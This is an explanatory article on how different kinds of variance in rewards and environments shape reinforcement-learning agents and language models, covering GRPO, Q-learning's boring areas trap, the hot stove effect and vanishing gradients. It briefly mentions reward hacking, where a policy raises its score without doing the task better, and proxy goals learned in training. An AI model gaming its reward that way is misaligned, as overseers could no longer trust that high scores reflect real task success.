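# How variance in rewards and environments shapes what AI agents learn

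## What can vary in training, and why the kinds must be kept apart

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a number that scores the result, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go, control robots and, more recently, solve mathematical problems in writing. Almost every part of this process can vary. The score may contain mistakes, the program's attempts may differ in quality, the world may respond differently to the same move, and the training tasks may be all alike or very mixed. The terms "variance" and "noise" are used for all of these, but a finding about one kind can be false of another.

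### The learning loop

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the subject, defines the basic terms. An *agent* acts in an *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state*, and the agent picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number for how good or bad things now are. For a simulated walking robot, the state might be the angles of its joints, the action a push from each motor, and the reward the distance it has just covered. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called its parameters.

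The *return* is the sum of all the rewards in an attempt, often with later rewards counting for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible random outcomes.

A return means little by itself. A return of 6 is good in a state from which the policy usually gets 4 and poor in one from which it usually gets 9. Most methods therefore keep a *value* estimate, the return to be expected from a given state under the current policy. The *advantage* of an action is how far its expected return lies above or below that value. The family of methods that matters most here, the *policy gradient*, uses advantages directly:

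$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $A$ is the advantage, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Following the gradient makes better-than-average attempts more likely and worse-than-average attempts less likely, in proportion to how much better or worse they were. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same introduction, explains that subtracting the average is safe because any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged. A good baseline also makes the gradient estimate vary less between batches of attempts.

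### Scoring a language model's answers

A language model fits the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model itself. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer, and has two common sources. A *reward model* is a second neural network, trained on comparisons between answers, that scores new ones. A *verifier* is an automatic check, such as a unit test or an answer key.

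In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI used both rule-based rewards and a learned reward model. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format so that a simple rule could check it, and in competition programming, its code was run against prepared test cases. For general helpfulness, a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers scored the responses. DeepSeek-AI kept reward models away from the reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task any better.

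The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an extra network to estimate values, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO drops it. The policy answers the same question several times (64 times in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*), and the group's own average serves as the baseline. For answer $i$ in a group of $G$, with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, the advantage is

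$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, so the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. The *mean* is 2/8 = 0.25. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. Right answers are 0.75 above the mean and wrong ones are 0.25 below, so the variance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, about 0.433. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, so each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58.

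If all eight attempts are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group produces no update to the policy. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the general rule for right-or-wrong rewards. With $k$ right answers out of $G$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, and the update is exactly that number times a direction pointing from the wrong answers towards the right ones. The rule leaves out two safeguards in the full method, a limit on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. From recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, the paper estimates that 44% of groups of eight are all right or all wrong, so the computation spent on them produces no update.

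Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts in training. With the division, a lone right answer among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for a right answer in an evenly split group. Without it, the advantages are closer, at 0.875 and 0.5. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the division favours questions on which the answers vary little in correctness, but removing it reduces the weight of hard questions with a few right answers, which may be the ones worth learning from.

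### Four kinds of variance

*Reward noise* is random error in the reward, so the same behaviour can get different scores at different times. Language models used as judges readily produce it. When DeepSeek-AI built the comparison data for its helpfulness model, it had a judge model compare each pair of answers four times, shuffling their order because position can affect the judgement. It then averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs with a clear gap. Errors that cancel out on average don't change the expected reward of any answer, so they don't change which policy is best. But they add noise to the estimate of the policy gradient, so the learner needs more attempts to get a good estimate, as OpenAI notes of terms in the gradient that average to zero.

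Many grading errors do not cancel out, though. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) takes programming as its main case, because unit tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail. A wrong program that passes earns the reward (a false positive), and a correct program that the checker rejects earns nothing (a false negative). The paper models both errors as random flips of the true label, and the outcome in its model depends on Youden's index, the rate at which right answers pass minus the rate at which wrong ones do. But a fixed set of tests makes the same mistake every time it scores the same program, so averaging repeated scores does not remove the error.

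*Reward variance* is how much the reward differs across one policy's answers to one prompt. It was 0.1875 in the example of the eight attempts. It may come from real differences in quality, from noise, or from both. Reward variance depends on the policy as much as on the grader. For example, a simple addition problem produces none if the model always gets it right, but a lot if the model gets it right half the time. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes the same point about learned reward models, which can produce high variance for one language model and low variance for another.

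*Transition noise* is randomness in what the environment does after a given action. In OpenAI's definition, a transition is deterministic when the state and action together determine the next state, and stochastic when they determine only its probabilities. For example, suppose a robot can cross a gap by a short ledge, for a return of 10, or take a longer route, for a return of 7. The ledge is better when it is dry. But if ice makes the robot fall one time in ten, for a return of −100, the ledge's average return drops to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and the longer route is better.

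If a ledge is dry but a faulty sensor randomly adds or subtracts 20 from the reported return, the learner sees returns that vary from one attempt to the next, just as it would on an icy ledge. The sensor's errors average to zero and the dry ledge is still the better route, whereas ice is part of the environment and a good policy has to take it into account. A learner that treats the sensor's errors like ice will avoid the dry ledge for no good reason.

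There is no transition noise when a language model only writes text, because each token extends the text before it. When the model browses the web or runs programs on a shared machine, the same command can return different results.

*Environment variety* is the range of different levels, tasks or simulated worlds in the training set. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions for reinforcement learning, all related to two collections of mathematics problems. The second reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* was considerably more varied, mixing mathematics, programming and logic with general requests from users. The number of questions is a poor measure of variety, since many thousands of near-copies add little. Variety across tasks is also different from randomness within a task, such as doors that open at random in a single maze. A set of a thousand different mazes is varied even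 if each maze is perfectly predictable.

### The same variance with and without information

The size of a variance does not show what caused it. For example, suppose two graders score the same four answers to a question, of which A and B are correct. If one grader uses an answer key and the other tosses a coin, their scores can still have the same variance.

| Answer | Correct? | Reward from the answer key | Reward from the coin |
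|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | 1 |
| B | yes | 1 | 0 |
| C | no | 0 | 1 |
| D | no | 0 | 0 |

Both columns of rewards have a mean of 0.5, a variance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and GRPO turns both into advantages of +1 and −1. With the answer key, the correct answers average +1 and the wrong ones −1, but with the coin both groups average 0. The coin's update is still not zero. It makes A and C more likely, and the next round of tosses may make B and D more likely instead.

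This limits Bay and Yearick's proposal to treat the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards as the prompt's learning signal. Their algebra holds for any marks of 1 and 0, including the coin's, but the signal reflects correctness only as far as the marks do. A training log would record the same standard deviation, 0.5, for both graders. Scoring the same four answers again would reveal the coin, because its marks would change, but detecting a faulty answer key that passes C every time requires someone to check the answers independently.

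### Variance in what training produces

Reward noise, reward variance, transition noise and environment variety are all features of training. The results of training can also vary, and "variance" can refer to either of two differences in them. Two agents trained identically except for the random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices) may behave differently. A single trained agent may also behave differently when given the same task twice.

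Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, studied differences between runs on simulated control tasks in which the agent sees only images. They picked the five tasks with the highest relative variance and trained the same agent on each with 40 seeds. In the walking task, several runs had made no progress after 500 of the 1,000 episodes, and most of those never recovered. To test whether unlucky starting conditions were the cause, the researchers ran pairs that shared the same initial network and early experience. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated. In the failing runs, they found that values inside the network had grown so large that the actions stuck at their extremes, where the gradient nearly vanishes.

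Bjorck and colleagues cut the average standard deviation between runs by more than a factor of three over 21 tasks, mainly by rescaling one layer of the network to a fixed size, without changing the tasks or rewards. They also found that scoring each agent on a limited number of episodes added little to the spread compared with the differences between runs. A wide spread between trained agents can therefore come from the learning method, and is not by itself evidence of noisy rewards or a noisy environment.

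A single trained language model's attempts at the same problem can vary widely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored 77.9% on problems from a mathematics competition when judged on single answers, and 86.7% when a vote among several answers decided. Voting would not have changed the score if the model had given the same answer each time. This variation between attempts is also distinct from reward variance, since eight correct solutions may use eight different methods and all earn a reward of 1.

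Variance in training also need not produce variance in behaviour. A robot that has learned about the icy ledge will take the long way round and collect a reward of 7 every time. Someone who saw only the trained robot could not tell whether it had encountered ice or had learned the wrong lesson from a faulty sensor.

Three questions remain about each kind of variance. The first is what the agent learns under it, which may be the intended skill, a distaste for variable rewards, or a proxy goal that earns nearly the same reward in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. The second is whether variance can ever help, as it would for an agent whose performance has a convex response, a curve that bends upward so that fluctuations in the input raise the average result. The third is what an overseer can still learn about the agent from repeated runs or from its written reasoning. Researchers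 call the usefulness of written reasoning for this purpose monitorability.

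## Q-learning agents that come to avoid variable rewards

An agent trained only to maximise its average reward can learn to avoid an option because its rewards vary, even when that option has the higher average reward. In *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning*, Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019) described one form of this, which they called the "Boring Areas Trap", in Q-learning, a method that chooses actions by comparing estimates of their value. The agent learns about an option only by choosing it. If a run of bad luck makes a good option look poor, the agent stops choosing it and gets no further evidence to correct its estimate.

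### How the trap works

Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, which is the return to expect from taking that action and acting well afterwards. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far each new result moves the estimate. The discount $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. A greedy agent always picks the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning also tends to overestimate values because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates, but the trap doesn't depend on that.

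The simplest setting is a two-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives rewards with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10. Only the immediate reward counts ($\gamma = 0$), the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent's estimates of the arms' average rewards start out correct, at 0 and 1.

The agent pulls the variable arm, as it should. If the reward is −12, the new estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−12) = −0.3. The steady arm now has the higher estimate, so the agent switches to it and receives 0 every time. The steady arm's estimate stays at 0, and the variable arm's stays at −0.3 because the agent never pulls it again. Any first reward below −9 has the same effect, and −9 is only one standard deviation below the mean. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, about 16% of agents get stuck on the steady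 arm after their first pull.

It helps to ask how much the estimate would wander if the agent kept pulling the variable arm regardless. Each update shrinks the old error by a factor of $1-\alpha$ and adds $\alpha$ times the new reward's deviation from the mean. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward, the long-run variance $V$ of the estimate has to satisfy $V = (1-\alpha)^2 V + \alpha^2 s^2$, which gives

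$$V = \frac{s^2\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

In the example, this variance is 100 × 0.1/1.9, or about 5.3, so the estimate has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.3, and would be below zero about a third of the time. If the rewards had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10, the estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.23 and would be below zero about seven times in a million.

These figures give the chance that the estimate is below zero at one moment. The chance of ever getting stuck is higher, because a greedy agent gets stuck the first time its estimate falls below zero. With a standard deviation of 10, most greedy agents would get stuck within a few dozen pulls. With a standard deviation of 1, getting stuck would take hundreds of thousands of pulls on average, but an agent that kept learning at the same rate would eventually get stuck too.

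The opposite mistake corrects itself, because an agent that overestimates the variable arm after good luck keeps pulling it, and the estimate comes back down. A greedy agent leaves the steady arm only after what Vivanti and colleagues call a complementary error, a run of bad results that pushes the steady arm's estimate below the variable arm's. This cannot happen if the steady arm always gives a reward of 0.

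### The bandit experiments

Vivanti and colleagues tested 100 agents on a task called the Broken-Armed Bandit. The left arm always gave a reward of 0, and the right arm gave an average reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 2.5. The learning rate was 0.05 and the discount factor was 0.95. The agents started with correct estimates and explored at random less and less as training went on. The researchers report that every agent eventually moved to the left arm and never recovered.

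The update rule as printed doesn't produce this result. With a discount of 0.95, the right arm's estimate adds up future rewards and settles around 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. If an agent keeps pulling the left arm, that arm's estimate decays towards 0, and the right arm's estimate would have to fall by about eleven standard deviations to stay below it. An agent that switches to the left arm should therefore switch back. With a discount of 0, the rule does produce the result, because the right arm's estimate would average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4 and would eventually fall below zero. Q-learning agents can therefore get stuck avoiding variable rewards, but this experiment is weak evidence about agents that look far ahead.

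A second demonstration, in *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?* (Vivanti, 2021), a follow-up to the first paper, fits the rule better. It shows a single agent that entered the trap at episode 40 and left it at episode 320. The better arm had a standard deviation of 7 and the worse one 0.5, with a discount of 0.9. The better arm's estimate would average 10 with a standard deviation of about 5, so it would occasionally fall below zero. The steady arm varied just enough for a similar error in its own estimate to release the agent. Vivanti describes the difference between the arms as one of "implicit exploration", meaning that an agent often abandons a variable option by accident but rarely abandons a steady one.

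Both papers propose a second mechanism, the "Manipulative Consultant". When a neural network estimates the values, training minimises its prediction error, which is lowest where rewards barely vary. The papers argue that the network will therefore come to recommend steady options. The evidence for this is thin. The bandit experiment found lower errors among agents on the steady arm, but it used a table instead of a network, so, as the 2019 paper acknowledges, the errors could not have influenced the agents' choices. An ordinary training step also fits the network only to experience already collected, with no term for how its predictions will change the experience collected later.

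### Adding noise, and the alternatives

The remedy in the 2019 paper is to make the steady options less steady. Vivanti and colleagues took the idea from an experiment by Gureckis and Love, in which a little noise in the rewards improved people's choices and a lot of noise made them worse. Their method, Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising, first watches the agent train for a while and sorts its experiences into bins by the size of the update each one caused. It measures the standard deviation $S_b$ of the rewards in each bin and then adds normally distributed noise, averaging zero, with standard deviation

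$$N_b = \sqrt{S_{max}^2 - S_b^2}$$

where $S_{max}$ is the largest standard deviation in any bin. This brings every bin up to the same variance without changing its average. In the worked example, the arm that always pays 0 would get noise with a standard deviation of 10. Its estimate would then wander as much as the other arm's, and the agent would leave either arm about equally easily.

On the Broken-Armed Bandit, most agents with the added noise ended up on the better arm, and the share was still rising slowly. The researchers also trained a neural network to steer a car through a suburb from camera images in AirSim, a realistic simulator. Training lasted 2,500 games, about nine hours, and they measured the longest drive in each stretch of 20 games. Once the noise began, at game 1,000, the car drove for longer than under the standard method, while adding the same amount of noise everywhere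 shortened the drives. But the researchers don't report the spread across random seeds, and Bjorck and colleagues' identically trained walking agents, described in the previous section, show how much two runs can differ by chance.

The noise also makes the agent less likely to stick with steady options that really are better, such as the long way round the icy ledge. It also requires an initial training period that covers the environment well, in a task that does not change afterwards. The argument doesn't apply directly to noise in a language model's rewards under GRPO, because GRPO keeps no estimate for each option. But GRPO also gets no evidence about answers the model has stopped giving.

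A smaller learning rate is the simplest alternative. At 0.01 instead of 0.1, the estimate in the worked example would be below zero about 8% of the time instead of 33%, but learning would take roughly ten times as many pulls. Clipping, which limits how much any one reward can change the policy, makes the agent less likely to get caught in the trap. Vivanti and colleagues point out that it also makes the agent less likely to escape, because it steadies both estimates. Clipping the rewards themselves can make the agent choose the worse option. If every return from the icy ledge had to lie between −10 and 10, a fall would count as −10 instead of −100, the ledge would average 8, and the agent would prefer it to the safe route's 7.

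More exploration gives the agent new evidence about the arm it has abandoned, but slowly. If an agent's estimate of the variable arm is stuck at −2 and the agent picks an arm at random on 1% of its turns, it will try the variable arm about once every 200 turns. Eleven average rewards would bring the estimate back above zero, which would take about 2,200 turns.

Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, proved that ε-greedy exploration does not remove the bias against variable rewards, even if the exploration never stops. An ε-greedy agent picks the option with the best average so far, except for a small share of random choices. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0, the other gives random rewards that average 0, and the share of random choices shrinks slowly enough that the agent never stops trying both. The chance that the agent picks the steady option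 then approaches 1. The proof tracks the running total of the variable option's rewards. When the total is above zero, the agent chooses that option on nearly every turn, so the total changes quickly. When it is below zero, the agent chooses that option only at random, so the total changes slowly and stays below zero almost all the time.

When both options have the same average reward, avoiding the variable one doesn't lower the agent's average reward. When the variable option has the higher average, the ε-greedy agent eventually finds it, because it averages all past rewards and its estimates settle down, whereas estimates made with a fixed learning rate keep fluctuating. But in a simulation where the variable option's average reward was 0.1 higher, the agent avoided it for a long time first.

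Haupt and Narayanan offer two corrections. The first gives more weight to rewards from options the agent was unlikely to choose, dividing each reward by the square root of the probability of choosing it. Dividing by the probability itself would make the estimates unbiased, but in simulation it made the agent favour risk. The correction worked with two options and failed when the researchers added a third. The second is optimism, a bonus for options the agent has seldom tried:

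$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of turns so far, $N$ is how often the agent has chosen the option, and $\rho$ sets the size of the bonus. An abandoned option's bonus keeps growing until the agent tries it again. The bonus addresses the cause more directly than noise does, and it works for any number of options if $\rho$ is large enough. But it requires counting how often the agent has tried each option. That is easy with two levers and much harder for a car steering by camera, where, as Vivanti notes, the competing policies are never listed.

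### The hot stove effect

Researchers studying human and organisational learning had described the same mechanism much earlier. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then won't sit on a cold one either. They showed that the habit of repeating whatever has worked biases people and firms against risky options even without a dislike of risk, the usual explanation for their apparent risk aversion. The habit also biases them against new options.

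They also found that the effect weakens when learning is slower (as with a small learning rate), less precise (as with added noise) or more forgetful. The drawback, in their analysis, is that such a learner also persists longer with options that really are bad.

A learner can underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that a learner who chooses an option less often after poor results will underestimate it. Most learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule also underestimate such options.

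Stopping can also be the best choice. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) considers a learner who maximises total discounted payoff by using the Gittins index, a rule that weighs what another try would teach against the payoff it might lose. According to the paper, when a bad outcome is unlikely enough, this learner either experiments forever and estimates the outcome's probability correctly, or stops at some point and overestimates it. Even the best possible strategy can therefore leave a learner too pessimistic about a risk, because learning more would not be worth the likely loss.

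### Risk attitudes built into the objective

Designers can also make an agent dislike variation on purpose. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, did this by changing how much the agent learns from good and bad surprises. If $\delta$ is the difference between the result and the current estimate $V$, their rule is

$$V \leftarrow V + 2\alpha\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\delta}}\,\delta$$

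When $\beta$ is zero, this is the ordinary update. When $\beta$ is negative, worse-than-expected rewards move the estimate more than better-than-expected ones do, and the agent becomes risk-averse. For normally distributed rewards, the estimate settles at the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance. An agent with $\beta = -0.02$ would value the arm with a mean of 1 and a variance of 100 at exactly 0, the same as the arm that always gives 0.

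The two kinds of avoidance differ in whether more experience ends them. Forcing an agent in the boring areas trap to pull the variable arm a few hundred times lets its estimate recover and ends the avoidance, provided its learning rate is low enough for the estimate to settle. An agent with a negative $\beta$ keeps avoiding the arm after more pulls because its valuation already takes the variance into account.

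In practice the two can be hard to separate. Delétang and colleagues trained five agents, with $\beta$ from −1 to 1, on many two-armed bandits. The agents had a memory, so this training taught them a general strategy for exploring a new bandit. Each bandit lasted 20 rounds and had one arm with a fixed payoff and one with a variable payoff. On the last round, agents with lower $\beta$ mostly needed a higher average payoff from the variable arm before they chose it. But the agent with $\beta = 0$, which should have been neutral, was slightly risk-averse.

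The researchers believe that random exploration during training caused this, but they did not test it. The hot stove effect could also explain it. An agent with only 20 rounds has good reason to give up on the variable arm after a few bad results, and it would then still underestimate that arm in the last round. Under either explanation, the agents learned to avoid variable rewards even though their objective was risk-neutral.

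In one experiment, 20 rats chose among four options that paid sugar pellets or imposed time-outs. Some options carried a less than 1% chance of a four-minute time-out, and thirteen rats avoided these almost completely, although this meant smaller gains and larger losses on ordinary turns. Their avoidance grew after they had experienced a long time-out, as expected from the hot stove effect. But a standard Q-learning model could not reproduce the rats' choices, and a model that gave rare, extreme outcomes a separate weight fitted them much better. This suggests something closer to a built-in attitude toward such outcomes. The long time-outs were also a real part of the task, so avoiding them was not necessarily an error.

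### Tests with language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested language-model agents for the trap. The closest is *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), in which two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose between two options 100 times. In one task, the safe option always gave 0, while the risky one gave 1 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise, for an average of −0.1. The models chose the risky option 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how its past results were presented, compared with 71% for people. They avoided it right after a loss of 10 but had mostly gone back to it one turn later. This is the reverse of the hot stove effect, but the trap could not arise in this task because the models also saw what the other option would have given each time, so they kept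 getting evidence about an option after they stopped choosing it.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models ready-made lists of past payoffs and asked them to choose. Models trained for mathematical reasoning chose much as a risk-neutral agent maximising average payoff would, while conversational models were considerably less consistent. A model that judges a fair sample well could still fall into the trap, because the trap biases which samples an agent collects.

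Some evidence suggests that language models stop sampling too early. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) used two arms with the same odds of paying. People divided their choices about evenly, but the models nearly always started with the first arm and, after early wins, tended to stay with it. In one setting, Gemini 2.5 chose the first arm 61% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points, so many runs must have stayed almost entirely on one arm. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, found similar rigidity when the better of two options changed during the task. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on bandits tend to choose the option that looks best so far.

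An agent that commits early can fall into the trap, but the arms in the rigidity study had the same variance, so we can't tell from its result whether models come to prefer steadier rewards. A direct test would need one arm with variable rewards and another with steady rewards and a slightly lower average. It must also hide the reward that the model would have received from the arm it didn't choose.

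## Reward models that score all answers nearly alike

A language model trained with policy gradients can stall when the rewards for its different answers to a prompt vary too little, whereas Q-learning agents can go wrong when one option's rewards vary too much. In the extreme case, when all the rewards in a GRPO group are identical, the group produces no update. But training slows down well before the rewards become identical, with learned reward models as well as with pass-or-fail checks.

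### Why a small spread gives a small gradient

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers is small, whatever the average reward. For example, if every answer a model is likely to give earns about 0.2 out of 1, the gradient is almost zero even though the model has plenty of room to improve.

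The simplest example is a policy that can only pass or fail and has a single parameter $z$, with a success rate of $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, so the expected reward is $p$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

This is also the variance of the reward. At a success rate of 50% it is 0.25, and at 2% it is 0.0196, about 13 times smaller. It is just as small at 98%, but there the policy has little left to learn.

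For a language model, Razin and colleagues proved the bound

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\rVert \le 6\,L\,C\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $V(x;\theta)$ is the expected reward on prompt $x$, with rewards between −1 and 1, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers. $L$ is the length of an answer in tokens, and $C$ measures how strongly the model's raw next-token scores respond to changes in its parameters. If $\sigma$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the largest possible gradient falls by a factor of 100.

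The proof splits the answers into those with rewards within a cutoff $c$ of the average and those with rewards further away, then bounds how much each group can add to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the further group has a total probability of at most $\sigma^2/c^2$, which limits its contribution to $4LC\sigma^2/c^2$. The gradient for a token depends on how much better the reward is after that token than after the alternatives. In the closer group that difference is at most $2c$, so these answers add at most $2LCc$. Setting $c = \sigma^{2/3}$ makes both terms proportional to $\sigma^{2/3}$, and their sum is the bound.

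Researchers already knew that the gradient vanishes when a policy nearly always gives the same answer, but language models rarely do that. The bound covers the more common case where a model gives many different answers that all earn about the same reward. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the combined gradient of a batch of prompts, and a prompt with a small spread in rewards still contributes only a tiny share of that gradient.

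### Prompts that barely improve

Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using two small, old models, GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts with a low average reward and almost no spread in rewards. In one of them, NarrativeQA, the task is to answer questions about a passage. Before finetuning, the model often continued the passage instead of answering, and its continuations all scored about equally badly.

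The researchers then trained the models with either reinforcement learning or supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to imitate reference answers. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial spread and the change in its average reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised finetuning. On a dataset of film reviews, where most prompts with a small spread already had high rewards, the correlation was 0.72 under both methods. Reinforcement learning also did worse, relative to supervised finetuning, on datasets where prompts with a small spread were more common.

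These correlations could also arise because a language model has so many possible answers that reinforcement learning never samples the good ones. To rule this out, the researchers used three classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each network to divide its guesses among several labels for each example, then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was outside the original set. On those examples, reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward in a reasonable time even with exact gradients, while supervised training did so quickly.

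The one-parameter policy shows how much slower reinforcement learning can be than supervised training. If the policy continuously follows the exact gradient of its success rate $p$, it needs 57 units of time to get from 2% to 50%, and 511 units if it starts at 0.2%. Supervised training, which raises the logarithm of $p$ instead of $p$, needs 4.9 and 7.2 units. Razin and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple linear model, in which the time needed grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$ for reinforcement learning and no faster than $\ln(1/\sigma)$ for supervised training.

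On the three affected GRUE datasets, a higher learning rate, a different sampling temperature and a bonus for varied output all failed to raise the reward, but a short period of supervised finetuning beforehand did raise it. On NarrativeQA, supervised finetuning with 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the usual steps let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after full supervised finetuning. A few examples of good answers apparently lead the model to produce some good answers itself, and reinforcement learning can then use the difference in reward between these and its worse answers.

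### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The 2024 experiments did not use rewards learned from human preferences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, of which Razin is also the first author, extends the analysis to them. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. Accuracy takes no account of how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often:

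| Answer | True quality | Compressed reward model | Spread-out reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.501 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.499 | 0.2 |

The compressed model ranks every pair correctly, while the spread-out model ranks B and C in the wrong order, which gives it an accuracy of two thirds. But if the policy has a separate adjustable score for each answer and follows the plain policy gradient, the true quality of its answers at first rises 400 times faster with the spread-out model.

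The paper's first theorem sets a minimum on the training time $t$ needed to raise the expected reward by a chosen amount:

$$t \ge \frac{\text{constant}}{\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{1/3}}$$

The variance is measured before training begins and averaged over the training prompts. The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the length of the answers and the model's sensitivity to its parameters. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. This holds for both the true reward and the reward used in training. The proof shows that low variance makes both the initial gradient and the higher derivatives small. The higher derivatives matter because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly during training.

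Two further theorems apply to policies with a separate score for each answer. The first shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks nearly every pair of answers wrongly can be fast, as long as it scores one good answer far above all the others. The second shows that the best reward model depends on the language model being trained. For example, a reward model that rewards only one solution works well for a language model that already finds that solution sometimes, but has little effect on a language model that almost never finds it. The theorems prove that such reward models exist, but they don't imply that training with accurate reward models is usually slow.

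To test this, the researchers trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used a strong existing reward model in place of human judgement to provide the "true" reward. They trained five weaker reward models on its preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from Pythia's own answers. They also made a compressed version of the true reward by multiplying it by 0.001 on half the prompts.

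| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an even mix | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on other models' answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of the two had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

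These correlations rest on only a few reward models, and among the five learned ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together. The comparison with the two perfectly accurate rewards separates their effects. The compressed reward is the more artificial test of the two because its slowness depends on the training method. The researchers used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would almost completely cancel the compressed reward's factor of 0.001. The paper reports that its conclusions hold under GRPO too, but those runs used public reward models, which differ in more than scale. The early lead over the uncompressed true reward is therefore stronger evidence.

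Accuracy matters more when a reward model only selects answers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The paper proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method, because only the order of the scores affects the choice.

### Groups that all pass or all fail

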